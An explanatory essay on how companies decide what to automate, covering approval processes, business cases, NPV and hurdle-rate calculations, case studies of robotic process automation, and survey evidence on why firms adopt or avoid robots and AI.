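# Who decides what companies automate, and what they weigh

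## How an automation project is proposed, approved and reviewed

An automation decision is a firm's choice to have a machine or software do a task that people do, or would otherwise do. It also covers which technology to use. Some decisions put robots on an assembly line. Others bring in office software that copies data from one system to another, checks documents or answers customers. More recently, this software has included AI systems that can do such work without a fixed rule for every step.

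One person rarely decides whether to automate. In a large company, a manager proposes the project, engineers or IT staff judge whether it can work, finance staff check the financial estimates, and an executive or the board approves the funding. Vendors and consultants supply much of the information. Each of these people knows things the others don't and is responsible for a different result, so the approval process can affect what the company automates.

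Invoice processing is an ordinary example. When a supplier emails an invoice, a clerk types the supplier's name, the date and the amount into the accounting system, compares them with the purchase order and the delivery note, queries any mismatch, and passes the rest on for payment. A mid-sized firm may do this thousands of times a month. Much of the detailed evidence on how companies propose, approve and review such projects dates from the 2000s and 2010s, before firms could buy AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Projects that use AI agents still need a budget and approval.

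### The proposal

A project's sponsor is the manager who proposes it and argues for it. For a project to automate invoice processing, this is typically the head of the accounts department, who knows the backlog, the error rate and which clerks will retire next year, but usually knows much less about the software. The department head's superiors watch the cost per invoice and the number of late payments.

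Knowledge of what could be automated often comes from outside the company. *A framework for implementing robotic process automation projects* (Herm, Janiesch and colleagues, 2022) draws on 35 published reports of real projects, eight interviews with practitioners, and workshops on projects at five companies in Germany and Switzerland. Robotic process automation uses software that logs in to existing programs and works through the same screens as an employee, so nobody has to rebuild those programs. In two of the five workshop cases, outside consultants first told the company about the technology, and consultants then guided the search for tasks to automate. Consultants bring experience from earlier clients, but they also earn more if a project goes ahead.

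At the British mobile operator Telefónica O2 the tip came from the head of finance, who told Wayne Butterfield, the head of back-office services, about a product from the software firm Blue Prism. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, describe a manager with good reason to listen. O2 had been moving back-office work to India since 2004, wages there were rising, the monthly volume had grown from about 400,000 transactions to more than a million, and Butterfield wanted to halve the headcount. (Blue Prism sponsored the research, and Butterfield is the only O2 employee whom the case study quotes, so its success story needs some caution.)

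The sponsor then has to pick a process. Nearly all the practitioners whom Herm and colleagues interviewed looked for tasks that come up often, and many wanted standard tasks with few exceptions. Many also advised starting in back-office departments such as accounting and finance. O2 automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Blanco, a German maker of kitchen sinks, was worried instead about staffing its monthly liquidity forecast. Only three trained employees could prepare it, they had three days to do it, and the company could hardly cover for one who fell ill.

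A firm may leave a task unautomated even when it is frequent and simple enough to suit a machine. For *Surfacing Automation Criteria*, Yi, Purao and colleagues (2009) studied a small payroll company in central Pennsylvania. They mapped its processes and interviewed its chief executive, operations manager and other staff, including a tax clerk, about why managers had automated some processes and not others. The researchers grouped the answers into 18 criteria. Six concern strategy and the firm's surroundings (its size, regulation, market share, business strategy, and how far competitors and clients had automated). Five concern the technology (quality, maturity, reliability, ease of use, and whether it can do the job at all). Four describe the process itself, such as whether the data already exist in electronic form and how much the human contact is worth. The remaining three include cost savings,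 efficiency, and whether employees can cope with another change at the time.

Some of the managers' reasons conflicted with efficiency. The firm could have automated the later steps of taking on a new client but kept them manual so that senior employees would get to know the client. It did not automate another process because no competitor had done so, and the managers feared that automating it would open that part of the market to rivals.

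Yi and colleagues did not weight or rank the criteria, so their study cannot show how often client contact outweighed a cost saving. It also covers only one small firm. Earlier research had warned about coordination between roles and about employees losing skills once a machine does the task. The managers did not mention coordination, and they touched on skills only indirectly, when they talked about needing workers who could learn the new system.

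### The choice of technology

When the accounts department wants to automate its invoices, someone has to choose how. The firm could buy a software robot, add an invoice module to its accounting system, have programmers connect the systems directly, or try an AI agent. It could also drop a step altogether. Before it automated anything, O2 abolished a routine check on whether orders had gone out, because the order process had become 99.99 percent accurate. Removing steps like this, along with other simplifications, cut the headcount by a tenth.

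Companies often seem to choose automation software without comparing it with the alternatives, although in principle they compare the options first. Of the 35 project reports that Herm and colleagues analysed, 30 described a trial of the software and only 9 described screening different technologies. More than 9 of the projects probably included screening, since published reports leave out a lot, but two of the interviewees also said that companies often skip this step. One consultant said that a simple spreadsheet macro is often enough, and another described firms where somebody is "convinced by a tool and that's it".

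IT staff are the most likely to object. They know which systems a new program could disrupt, they answer for outages and security, and they tend to get little credit for savings in another department. At O2, they already ran a business process management system, automation software that needs programmers, and they doubted that the company needed anything else. So O2 tried both that system and Blue Prism's software. Within two weeks, Blue Prism's consultants automated two simple, high-volume tasks, including SIM card replacement. An in-house team took three weeks to automate SIM card replacement and a similar task with the existing system.

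Blue Prism and the in-house system differed little technically, but their financial projections were far apart. Automating ten processes with Blue Prism was projected to earn back its cost in ten months and bring a net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years. The in-house system was projected to take up to three years to earn back its cost and to bring no net benefit over the same period. Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to staffing. The in-house system required IT developers, whereas Butterfield could run Blue Prism with process-improvement staff he already had, at no extra cost to his department's budget. Those employees' time still had value to O2, since they could have been improving other processes. A comparison based on one department's budget can therefore favour a technology partly because of whose staff it uses.

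### The business case

The business case is the document that sets out a project's expected costs, benefits and risks to win approval. For *Multi-Dimensional Performance Frameworks and Strategic Investment Decisions*, Harris, Northcott and colleagues (2018) interviewed managers at two Nordic food manufacturers, two Egyptian manufacturers and two universities in the London region. They note that the standard format is often still a financial analysis with a separate narrative for everything else. Companies rarely set any criterion for acceptance beyond a financial target.

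Several people contribute to the financial part of the proposal. The sponsor supplies the number of invoices and the minutes each one takes, the vendor quotes a price, and IT estimates the cost of connecting the systems. A finance analyst puts these figures into a spreadsheet. The analyst knows what return the company expects on its money and is responsible for keeping the budget sound, but has probably never processed an invoice.

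Suppose the software costs €100,000 to buy and install, and then saves €45,000 a year for three years, after licence fees. The payback period, which is the time a project takes to earn back its initial cost, is about two years and three months. This measure is easy to explain in a meeting, but it leaves out anything after the payback date and treats a euro in year three as worth the same as a euro today.

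Net present value corrects for both. It is the sum of a project's future cash flows, each discounted for the time until it arrives, minus the initial cost:

$$\text{NPV} = -C_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C_0$ is the initial cost, $C_t$ the net cash flow in year $t$, $T$ the number of years and $r$ the discount rate. At 10 percent, the three savings of €45,000 are worth about €40,900, €37,200 and €33,800 today. They add up to €111,900, so the net present value is about €11,900, and the project is worth doing.

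Approval also depends on the hurdle rate, the minimum rate of return a firm requires from a project. Analysts either use the hurdle rate as the discount rate, $r$, or compare it with the project's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the net present value is zero. The invoice software's internal rate of return is between 16 and 17 percent, so a firm with a hurdle rate of 10 percent would accept the project and a firm with a hurdle rate of 20 percent would reject it.

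The result is sensitive to the estimated saving. If the software saves €40,000 a year instead of €45,000, the net present value at 10 percent drops just below zero. The sponsor, who wants the project, is also the main authority on that estimate. Most of the saving is clerks' time, which saves the firm money only if it pays for fewer hours, avoids hiring, or gives the clerks work it would otherwise have paid someone else to do.

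Companies put less work into a detailed financial evaluation when management already believes in the technology, according to one practitioner in the study by Herm and colleagues and the participants from Sparda-Bank Hessen, a cooperative bank.

The business case can also determine how people and software will share the work. Rossmann and colleagues interviewed companies about how they automate and found three phases that overlap and repeat. In the analysis phase, a company works out its requirements and studies the existing process. In the business case phase, it compares costs and benefits. In the task design phase, it draws up scenarios for the future process, each with a different split between people and machines. To the researchers' surprise, the interaction between people and machines was a by-product of these scenarios rather than something companies consciously designed. Companies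 chose among the scenarios based on the business case.

For invoices, one scenario might have the software read each document while a clerk confirms every entry. In another, the software could handle everything except mismatches, which one clerk would deal with all day. The second scenario needs fewer hours, so it will usually look better on a spreadsheet. But the formula doesn't account for whether a clerk who sees only mismatches will still notice a wrong invoice that happens to match. Some firms may do more deliberate design than they described, since people in interviews report only what they remember and choose to tell. Rossmann and colleagues conclude that researchers who study the division of work between people and machines should include both financial figures and unquantifiable considerations in their models.

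### Approval

Companies limit how much spending each level of management can approve. A department head might approve a small software licence and a finance director the €100,000 invoice project, but only the board could approve a new factory. Harris and colleagues found strict limits at one of the Nordic food manufacturers, where the board approves every major strategic investment.

Boards and executives are responsible for the company's overall results, but they know the least about the work a project would automate. At that same manufacturer, staff calculate several scenarios for a major investment and test the most critical assumptions, but they present only the base case in the final proposal. The company almost always accepts projects that meet its minimum financial return, and sometimes accepts ones that fall short, often for environmental or social reasons. A committed and influential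 individual also plays a large part in winning over top managers while the plan is still being developed.

The other Nordic manufacturer was building a meat-processing plant that it expected to cut direct labour costs by about half. Its chief financial officer described the company's approach as entirely financial. The chief operating officer agreed that the numbers had to come first, but added that "the real decision is based on judgement".

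Decisions about office automation are often made well below board level. Departments can set up software robots and pay for them from their own budgets. O2 expanded from 20 robots to 75, and then to more than 160 by 2015, which were estimated to do the work of hundreds of full-time employees. Approval limits apply to a project's cost, and when each step is cheap, senior managers can infer little from its cost about how many jobs the steps will affect in total.

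Sometimes an automation project starts before anyone has approved it. Butterfield ran his trial at O2 without telling IT. The robot worked so fast that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder, and he nearly lost his job when they traced the activity to him. He later defended the approach: "I'd rather apologize for something I've done than seek permission".

Legal and risk staff review the vendor's contract, the handling of personal data and the controls against fraud. They have reason to be careful because they take the blame for a breach but share in none of the savings. They can do the most when they see a project before the sponsor has promised a launch date. In Germany, the project may also have to go to the works council, which is elected by employees and has legal rights to information, consultation or consent. The participants from Sparda-Bank Hessen advised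 involving the council no later than the pilot. A consultant who had worked for Siemens wanted to brief it earlier, while the company was still deciding whether automation fitted its strategy.

### Pilot and rollout

When software is cheap, companies often run the pilot before approval, rather than after it as a textbook would advise, and use the pilot's numbers in the business case. The pilot also helps win support for the project. Several practitioners told Herm and colleagues that the point of a pilot is to let coworkers see the software work, and one thought technical feasibility "more or less irrelevant" at this stage. Participants from the cosmetics and pharmaceuticals company Weleda disagreed. They wanted the pilot to run on systems typical of the company, so that success would be evidence that the software could work elsewhere in the company.

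At rollout, the software needs a login and permissions, as a new employee does. Sparda-Bank Hessen introduced its first robot in the staff magazine under the name "Robert Bot". The bank also had to split one process among several robots because the rules forbid a single employee to carry out all of it. Similarly, in an accounts department, whoever enters an invoice should not also release the payment.

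This is also when a company finds out what its employees had been doing without instructions. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have realised that each of them wanted one phone, but the robot shipped every order. O2 had believed its rules for such processes were complete, but it had to add what Butterfield called "common sense" rules afterwards. A similar problem can arise with invoices when a supplier sends the same bill twice, once by email and once by post, with slightly different reference numbers.

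Weleda could not fully automate event registrations that arrived by email, so its software now gives an employee extra information and hints for the cases that fail. O2's robots at first ran two to three times slower than people, and the company needed about 16 weeks to fix the computers they ran on. Delays like that postpone the savings, which can erase a project's net present value if it is small.

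### The post-audit

In a post-audit, a firm checks whether the costs and benefits of a running project match what was promised. For the invoice software, after a year or so, someone from finance or internal audit would count the hours that clerks still spend on invoices, add up what the firm paid for licences and repairs, and compare the result with the €45,000 in the business case.

Many firms never check a completed project's results against the original estimates. Harris and colleagues cite earlier research that most organisations, certainly in the United Kingdom, lack a well-developed procedure for doing so. Of the six organisations they studied, both Nordic food manufacturers had a procedure and compared actual profitability with the estimates. One university talked about starting such checks for new products, and nobody at the other three organisations mentioned them. The researchers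 suspect that thin margins in food manufacturing explain the difference, though six organisations are too few to tell.

The check gets dropped because the sponsor has little to gain from it and may have moved to another job by then, and the analyst has next year's proposals to get through. Many firms rely instead on reports from the project's own team. Blanco keeps updating its business case and regularly presents the results to management to keep management's support. O2 reported a payback period of 12 months and a three-year return of 650 to 800 percent, while *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a later article on the same programme, gives annual returns of up to 200 percent. The 2015 case study mentions no separate check of its figures. O2 found the job savings hard to total because some employees had moved to other work and the business had kept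 growing.

Without post-audits, a company has no good way to learn whether its project sponsors are too optimistic, and outsiders have to infer the reasons for a decision from documents written to support it. Researchers have offered four main explanations. The most familiar is that firms automate where they expect the highest return, and that the business case is a fair record of their reasons. Another is that managers automate to gain control over how, and how fast, people work. A third is that the decision results from bargaining among departments, managers and workers who want different things and have unequal power. The fourth is that rivals, investors and consultants persuade managers that waiting is too risky.

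## The view that firms automate where the expected return is highest

Economists usually explain automation by cost. A firm automates a task when a machine's full cost per unit of output, including installation and mistakes, is lower than the cost of having people do it. Managers may argue for months and consultants may oversell a project, but over time the cheaper method becomes standard. A company that pays clerks to do what software could do for half the price has higher costs than its rivals, as does one that buys robots it can't keep busy. Either company loses orders until it corrects the mistake, shrinks or closes.

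This view doesn't require managers to be good at calculating returns. They can copy a competitor, follow a rule of thumb or guess, and the market will still favour the firms that happen to choose correctly. Evidence that managers don't calculate returns therefore doesn't refute the view, though evidence that firms choose badly for decades and still survive would count more strongly against it.

Some managers describe competitive pressure to invest in technology. *Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) reports on a mostly unionised Ohio maker of storage and construction equipment that spent $250,000 on a data system. Employees scan a barcode when they start and finish each task, so managers can see the same day how long each one took. The manager said that without such measures, which raise productivity by 1 or 2 percent, the company would lose out to open-shop manufacturers,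 where workers don't have to join a union.

### The cost condition

Economists who study automation often treat production as a set of tasks instead of a set of jobs. People and machines have different advantages in each task, and the firm divides the work according to cost. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply this approach to AI agents. They add the cost of risk to both sides of the comparison, and they spread the cost of developing an AI system over the number of times the firm uses it. A simple version of the condition, per unit of output, is that a firm automates when

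$$\frac{a\,(P+I)}{Q}+m+e_M L_M \;<\; \frac{w}{q}+e_H L_H$$

The left side is the machine's cost. $P$ is its purchase price, and $I$ is the cost of fitting it into the firm's other equipment, software and routines. The factor $a$ turns their sum into an equal yearly charge over the machine's life, including the return the firm requires on its money. (For a life of $T$ years and a required return of $r$, $a = r/(1-(1+r)^{-T})$.) $Q$ is the number of units the machine handles in a year, and $m$ is the running cost per unit, such as electricity, licence fees, repairs and supervisors' wages. $e_M$ is the share of units the machine gets wrong, and $L_M$ is the average cost of one of its errors.

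On the right, $w$ is the hourly cost of a worker, including benefits and training, and $q$ is the number of units the worker finishes in an hour. The worker's error rate is $e_H$, and the average cost of a worker's error is $L_H$.

Suppose a firm processes 60,000 invoices a year. Setting up and integrating an AI agent costs €60,000 a year, or €1 per invoice, and running it costs another 30 cents per invoice. The agent gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, at an average cost of €100 per error, which adds €2 and brings the total to €3.30 per invoice. A clerk costs €3 per invoice and gets 0.5 percent wrong, which adds 50 cents, for a total of €3.50. The firm should automate, since it would save 20 cents per invoice. With only 40,000 invoices a year, the agent would cost €3.80 per invoice, and the clerks should keep the work. They should also keep it at 60,000 invoices if the agent's error rate turns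 out to be 3 percent.

Banerjee and colleagues show that a firm minimising its costs in this way gives a whole task to the cheapest option, unless there is a tie or a rule that people must do some share. If AI gets cheaper gradually, a firm may therefore change nothing for years and then hand over the entire task. A firm that is very worried about compliance or its reputation can also have good reason to prefer people even when the AI is cheaper to run. These findings describe what would minimise a firm's costs, and firms may not actually behave this way.

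Some broad patterns do fit this view. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms about their use of AI, robots, automated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing in 2016 to 2018. Firms that paid higher wages were more likely to use these technologies, as one would expect if $w$ matters. Larger firms were also more likely to use them, as one would expect if $Q$ matters. Only 2 percent of firms used robots, but those firms employed 15.7 percent of workers. These patterns are weak evidence, though, because large and well-paying firms probably also have more engineers and more cash, and are approached by more consultants.

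$Q$ should also include only output the firm can use. In UCSB College of Engineering's *Why COVID Is Not Driving A Robot Revolution*, the researcher Matt Beane describes companies that could sort goods four times faster with a robot but don't use one, because the rest of the building can't deliver goods that fast. They would first have to change five earlier processes, which takes years.

### A robot cell at two hurdle rates

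The required return is only one part of $a$, but it can by itself determine whether a firm automates. Suppose a robot cell (a robot together with its conveyors, sensors and safety fence) costs €500,000 installed and saves €140,000 a year for eight years, after running costs. Its net present value is about €305,000 at a required return of 8 percent and about −€34,000 at 25 percent. The payback period is 3.6 years in both cases.

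Whether the cell meets the cost condition depends on the return the firm requires. At 8 percent, the money tied up in the cell costs about €87,000 a year, and at 25 percent it costs about €150,000. The annual saving of €140,000 covers the first cost but not the second. The cell's internal rate of return is about 22.5 percent, so a firm should buy it if its hurdle rate is lower than that.

The analyst may also have left out gains in quality. Perhaps the cell spoils fewer parts and customers send fewer back, which together is worth €60,000 a year.

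| | Yearly benefit | Net present value at 8% | Net present value at 25% | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | €140,000 | +€305,000 | −€34,000 | 3.6 years |
| With quality gains | €200,000 | +€649,000 | +€166,000 | 2.5 years |

The stricter firm now approves the cell comfortably, although the machine is exactly the same as before.

### Kaplan's criticism of how firms did the sums

Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard, criticised appraisals of this kind in *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (1986). CIM is computer-integrated manufacturing, in which computers link and control the machines in a factory. Kaplan thought that firms set their hurdle rates too high, left out benefits that were hard to measure, and compared the investment with doing nothing, which they assumed would let business carry on as before.

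The robot cell illustrates the first two complaints. If the firm's cost of capital is 8 percent, a hurdle rate of 25 percent makes it turn down €305,000 of value. If it also counted the quality gains, it would approve the cell even at the 25 percent hurdle rate.

*Management Accounting in the Future Manufacturing Environment*, an appendix to the 1986 book *Toward a New Era in U.S. Manufacturing*, lists the benefits that firms tended to omit: better quality, smaller inventories, less floor space, shorter lead times, and the flexibility to make redesigned products on the same equipment. Firms concentrated on savings in labour, materials and energy, and sometimes counted only one or two years of them. Even three years is too short for the robot cell to break even, since its net present value over that period is about −€139,000 at a discount rate of 8 percent.

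Berger and colleagues visited an Arizona company that had sent parts out for nickel plating because the process is hazardous, and had waited 14 to 28 days to get them back. The company then bought a robot that could do the plating in its own plant, at a distance from the workers. Because a subcontractor had been doing the work, a business case based on the company's own wage savings would have put the robot's benefit at roughly zero.

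The "do nothing" mistake is harder to spot on a spreadsheet. If competitors are buying the same equipment, a firm without it will lose orders, so the profit that the equipment protects counts as a benefit. Suppose that without the robot cell, the firm would lose €50,000 of profit a year from the third year on. Including that loss raises the net present value at a 25 percent discount rate from −€34,000 to about +€60,000, even without the quality gains. But a sponsor can abuse this correction to justify almost any project by predicting large enough losses without it, and nobody can check the prediction once the firm has bought the machine.

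The accounting methods of the time could also overstate the return on a machine. Many companies allocated factory overheads to products in proportion to direct labour, and in highly automated plants the overhead charge had reached 1,000 to 2,000 percent of the labour cost, according to the appendix. An analyst who used such a rate in a business case would count another €10 to €20 of overhead savings for every €1 of wages a machine saved, even though the company would go on paying much of that overhead.

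One remedy is to keep the discounting method and correct its inputs, as a 1987 article summarised by Management And Accounting Web recommended. The article separated direct benefits such as lower labour costs, indirect benefits such as lower administrative costs, and intangible benefits such as flexibility, and suggested different criteria for investments that bring each. *Capital-Budgeting Systems and Capabilities Investments in U.S. Companies* (2011), a study of the decades after the Second World War, instead attributes the decline of many American industries in the 1970s and 1980s to the budgeting systems themselves, rather than to a high cost of capital or short horizons. It argues that the systems obscured the value of organisational capabilities that were hard to quantify. If so, lower hurdle rates alone would not have helped much.

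If Kaplan's criticism was right, firms automate where the *measurable* return is highest. That favours a machine that replaces a countable number of workers over one that mainly prevents defects.

### Why a strict threshold can make sense

Hurdle rates have stayed high since Kaplan wrote. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, surveyed finance chiefs of US companies and matched the answers to the companies' financial records. They wrote to thousands and got 127 replies, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017). The average cost of capital was about 8 percent, and the average discount rate for a new project was 15 percent. John Graham, a finance professor at Duke University, told CFO (2017) that the gap had grown in recent decades, because the cost of capital had fallen while the average hurdle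 rate stayed high. (The robot cell would still pass at 15 percent, with a net present value of about +€128,000.)

Jagannathan and colleagues think much of the premium reflects a shortage of managers' time, since whoever runs a new project is unavailable for the next one. If the only engineer who could install the robot cell could instead lead a project worth €400,000, the firm should turn down the cell and its €305,000. Firms that reported such a shortage added a larger premium than the others. Firms with plenty of cash also used higher rates, and financially constrained firms added less, the opposite of what one would expect if the premium came from a shortage of money.

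Part of the premium is harder to defend because firms also raised their discount rates for company-specific risks, which shareholders can avoid by owning shares in many companies. Managers can't spread their careers across companies in the same way, and Kellogg Insight suggests they may be protecting their jobs and reputations.

A high threshold can also correct for sponsors' optimism. If sponsors routinely overstate savings by a quarter, a project that promises 22.5 percent, like the robot cell, actually earns about 15 percent. But a uniform correction penalises honest sponsors and, as *WACC and Hurdle Rates* warns, leads others to inflate their projections. The robot cell's sponsor could clear the 25 percent hurdle by claiming a saving of just over €150,000 instead of €140,000. In Chen and Jiang's (2004) model, from *Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information*, a strict hurdle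 instead gives a manager more reason to find out about a project before proposing it, and the firm accepts the loss of some worthwhile projects in return.

Then there is the value of waiting. Dobbs, in *How Bad Can Short Termism Be?*, models a project with a fixed cost that the firm can't recover and a yearly cash flow that moves up and down at random. The firm can invest now or later. Investing at the first moment when the net present value is positive would be a mistake, because the cash flow might soon fall. The firm should wait until the cash flow reaches $M$ times the break-even level, where

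$$M=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1-1}$$

and $\lambda_1$ depends on the cost of capital and on the growth and volatility of the cash flow. With a cost of capital of 8 percent, no growth and a volatility of 20 percent a year, $M$ is about 1.64. A project with an unending cash flow breaks even when it earns 8 percent of its cost each year, so the firm should hold out for about 13 percent. That isn't far from the 15 percent that finance chiefs reported. To justify 25 percent, the volatility would have to be nearly 50 percent.

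Dobbs cites surveys in which firms set hurdle rates at least five percentage points above the cost of capital and often also demanded payback within two to four years. He found that firms applying such fixed rules to every project lose fairly little, relative to ideal decisions, if the projects have growth prospects or at least moderate volatility. Accepting every project with a positive net present value could do worse. Competition may have failed to drive out these crude rules because firms lose too little by using them.

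The model assumes, however, that no rival can take the opportunity while the firm waits. Kaplan's point about the "do nothing" baseline depends on the opposite assumption. A supplier can lose customers by waiting if its rivals are installing the same robots, while a firm in a secure niche may lose nothing. The right hurdle rate therefore depends partly on the competition.

Firms can also use a hurdle rate to bargain. Rice Business reports that John Barry, Bruce Carlin, Alan Crane and John Graham found that firms often set hurdle rates well above their cost of capital and use them to shape and negotiate deals. A firm that insists on a 25 percent return could pay at most about €466,000 for the robot cell, which gives the seller a reason to take €34,000 off the price. An outsider who sees only the hurdle rate might think the firm is reluctant to invest when it is negotiating a lower price.

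### The missing robots

Between 2018 and the start of the pandemic in 2020, Berger and colleagues at MIT visited factories to find out how manufacturers choose new technology. They interviewed owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. Ten were divisions of multinationals, and the other 34 were firms with fewer than 500 employees. The researchers asked what each company had bought in the past five years and what had happened to the person who used to work on the old machine. They had read forecasts that robots would replace workers on a large scale, and they expected to see this happening.

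They found very few robots. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105, but Japanese suppliers had bought it and brought it into their own supply networks. Its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. All the other small and mid-sized firms in Ohio had together bought one robot in five years. Those in Arizona had bought three, and those in Massachusetts one. Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021) gives slightly higher numbers for Arizona and Massachusetts, but the difference is too small to matter. Robots were also scarce at the larger companies.

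The owners were not afraid of technology. Almost all the companies had bought other new equipment or software, including laser cutters, 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools, which the researchers did not count as robots.

Several owners said they wanted a robot but had never won a big enough order to justify one. Most of these firms make many different parts in small batches for customers in different industries. One supplier to Tesla said he would have bought a robot if he had known four years earlier how much Tesla would end up ordering, but Tesla made no long-term commitment. For a firm in his position, the robot cell from the example would be worth €305,000 at 8 percent if the orders lasted eight years. If they stopped after two and the firm had no other use for the cell, it would lose about €250,000.

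The few firms that had robots each used them for a single operation, although a firm can in principle reprogram a robot for the next order. An Arizona company needed almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do well, and blamed "hubris" for the delay. A robot's purchase price is only about a quarter of the total cost of installing it. Much of the rest goes on programming and surrounding equipment, which the firm may have to change for a new task. By that measure, the robot in the €500,000 cell costs about €125,000, and halving its price would cut the project's cost by only an eighth.

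Some of the reluctance came from experience. One chief executive had unused robots from the 1980s in a corner of his warehouse. Another distrusted the specialist firms that install robots, and claimed that they win business by telling a client's competitors how they solved the client's problems.

When these manufacturers bought equipment, they often already had work for it. One bought its third robotic welding cell for a job that covered most of the down payment. Another kept milling machines from the 1940s alongside new computer-controlled ones. The old machines take about 20 hours to set up, compared with a few hours for the new ones, but they then produce more parts with greater precision. That makes them better for long runs, while the new machines suit short ones. The owner still looks for used machines of the old type.

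This is close to what the cost condition predicts. An owner who waits for a larger order is waiting for a larger $Q$, even if he has never used the formula.

It is less clear that competition would have corrected these owners if they had been wrong. Before the pandemic, MIT researchers returned to 21 companies they had studied in 2012, and all but two had hired more workers and were doing more business. The owners may have judged well, although companies that had closed in the meantime could not have been in this group. But small manufacturers have also fallen far behind large ones in sales per employee. Berger and colleagues cite figures showing that plants with more than 500 workers had about 22 percent higher sales per employee than smaller plants in the early 1970s, and 96 percent higher by 2012. Sales per employee don't measure profit, and small suppliers may do work that large plants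 don't want. Even so, a gap this wide would be surprising if competition quickly eliminated firms that invest too little.

### Whether firms that call robots "not applicable" ever checked

A much larger survey raises doubts about how many firms make even a rough calculation. The 2023 Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2024), received answers from 490,000 US businesses. Among manufacturers, 55 percent said that robots were not applicable to their business, and another 21 percent did not know. Some 14 percent said that robots were applicable but didn't use them, and 8.3 percent used them. These figures come from ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem*. ITIF, a think tank that wants American firms to buy more robots, considers the first two groups shockingly large and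 blames Wall Street for pressing companies to keep their assets low.

*The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on the same survey, reads it more sympathetically. Among firms in all industries that considered robots applicable, about one in five of the smallest (one to four employees) used them, compared with about four in five of the largest (25,000 or more). For specialised software, the shares were about four in five of the smallest and nine in ten of the largest. The gap is much wider for robots, though the figures for the largest firms rest on small numbers. The essay attributes this difference to the cost of fitting a robot into a particular workplace, which a small firm can't spread over enough output. Some of the firms that answered "not applicable" may have ruled robots out for the same reason.

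The answers don't show which manufacturers did a calculation, because a manufacturer could choose "not applicable" after getting three quotes or after ten seconds' thought. Most of the 55 percent probably never made a formal estimate, which was sensible for many of them. An estimate takes time, and the owner of a shop that makes a hundred different parts a month can see without one that a €500,000 cell for a single part won't pay for itself.

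Firms that rule out robots at a glance may be relying on outdated reasons. An owner whose opinion of robots dates from a bad purchase in the 1980s will not notice when integration becomes cheap enough to make a robot worthwhile. The survey can't distinguish such owners from those who are right to rule robots out. A better test would give free engineering assessments to a random selection of the firms that answered "not applicable" and count how many then bought a robot. The share that did would show how often a quick judgement had overlooked an expected return that was already there.

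### The reasons that firms give

The Census Bureau has also asked firms why they adopted a technology. In the 2019 survey, firms could tick any of six reasons: to automate tasks performed by labour, to upgrade outdated processes, to improve the quality or reliability of processes, to expand the range of goods or services, to adopt standards and accreditation, or "some other reason".

Quality was the most common reason firms gave for using advanced technologies. Firms that cited it employed between 68 and 80 percent of the workers at firms using each technology, according to the Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023). Firms that cited automating labour employed 54 percent of the workers at firms using AI and 66 percent at firms using robots. These percentages give more weight to large employers. According to CEPR's *New technologies,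 automation and productivity across US firms*, which counts each firm once, nearly 30 percent of AI users and 40 percent of robot users cited automating labour. Replacing labour is thus more often a motive in large firms, where a machine's cost is spread over more work.

The MIT interviews add some detail. The managers who wanted new technology in order to eliminate jobs were mainly in large firms, and some of them hoped for a "lights-out factory" with no workers at all. But just as many managers of large companies rejected the idea, because their best suggestions for improving production came from the factory floor. A company that sells robotic systems told the researchers that most of its customers don't reduce their headcount, and that "quality is the number one reason people automate". (A robot seller has an obvious interest in saying so.)

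In the 2023 survey, which covers adoption between 2020 and 2022, 50.8 percent of businesses that used robots wanted to automate tasks performed by people, 43.6 percent wanted better or more reliable processes, and 41.8 percent wanted better goods or services. The Census Bureau (2025) found no statistically significant difference between the three. Businesses that used AI most often wanted better processes (45.8 percent), though these answers predate most of the AI agents that firms can now buy.

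Whichever technology they used, firms most often said that it had not changed their number of workers. Among robot users, 9.5 percent reported an increase and 8.1 percent a decrease. These answers are consistent with the cost condition, because a firm that saves hours on one task can use them on another or sell more. The Census Bureau's researchers also point out that firms may not want to admit to job cuts, even in a confidential survey.

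The prominence of quality among the answers supports Kaplan's complaint that an estimate based only on labour misses much of what firms want from a machine. But these answers can't show that expected return drives the decision. "To automate tasks performed by labour" describes what the machine does, and a firm might want that for several reasons. In the 2019 survey, a manager who had bought robots to weaken a union, impress investors or keep up with a competitor would have had to tick "some other reason" or one of the more acceptable-sounding options.

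## The view that managers automate to gain control over work

A worker who understands a job better than the manager does has some control over how long it takes. On one view, managers automate partly to stop depending on such workers, even when they aren't sure it will save money. This motive would rarely appear in a business case, because a sponsor could hardly list greater control over workers as a benefit.

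The best-known evidence comes from American metalworking after the Second World War. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) asked why industry had automated its machine tools in one way when another was available. Noble was a historian of technology with Marxist views who taught at MIT. He interviewed or wrote to many of the engineers involved. His *Forces of Production* (2011), first published in 1984, gives a fuller account.

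### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts a piece of metal into shape. In the 1940s, a machinist set the cutting speed and the rate at which the tool advanced, and adjusted both by eye, ear and touch. Carmakers could automate a line that made one part in huge numbers, but machine tools mostly made small batches of different parts, so an automatic control was useful only if a shop could easily switch it from one part to the next.

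Machinists also used their control of the machine to limit output, a practice known as pacing. Where a firm paid by the piece, a machinist who worked too fast risked a cut in the rate, and a crew that finished early risked layoffs. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, had tried to stop pacing by moving the machinists' knowledge into management's handbooks. But the sociologist Donald Roy, who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s, found that pacing was still common there.

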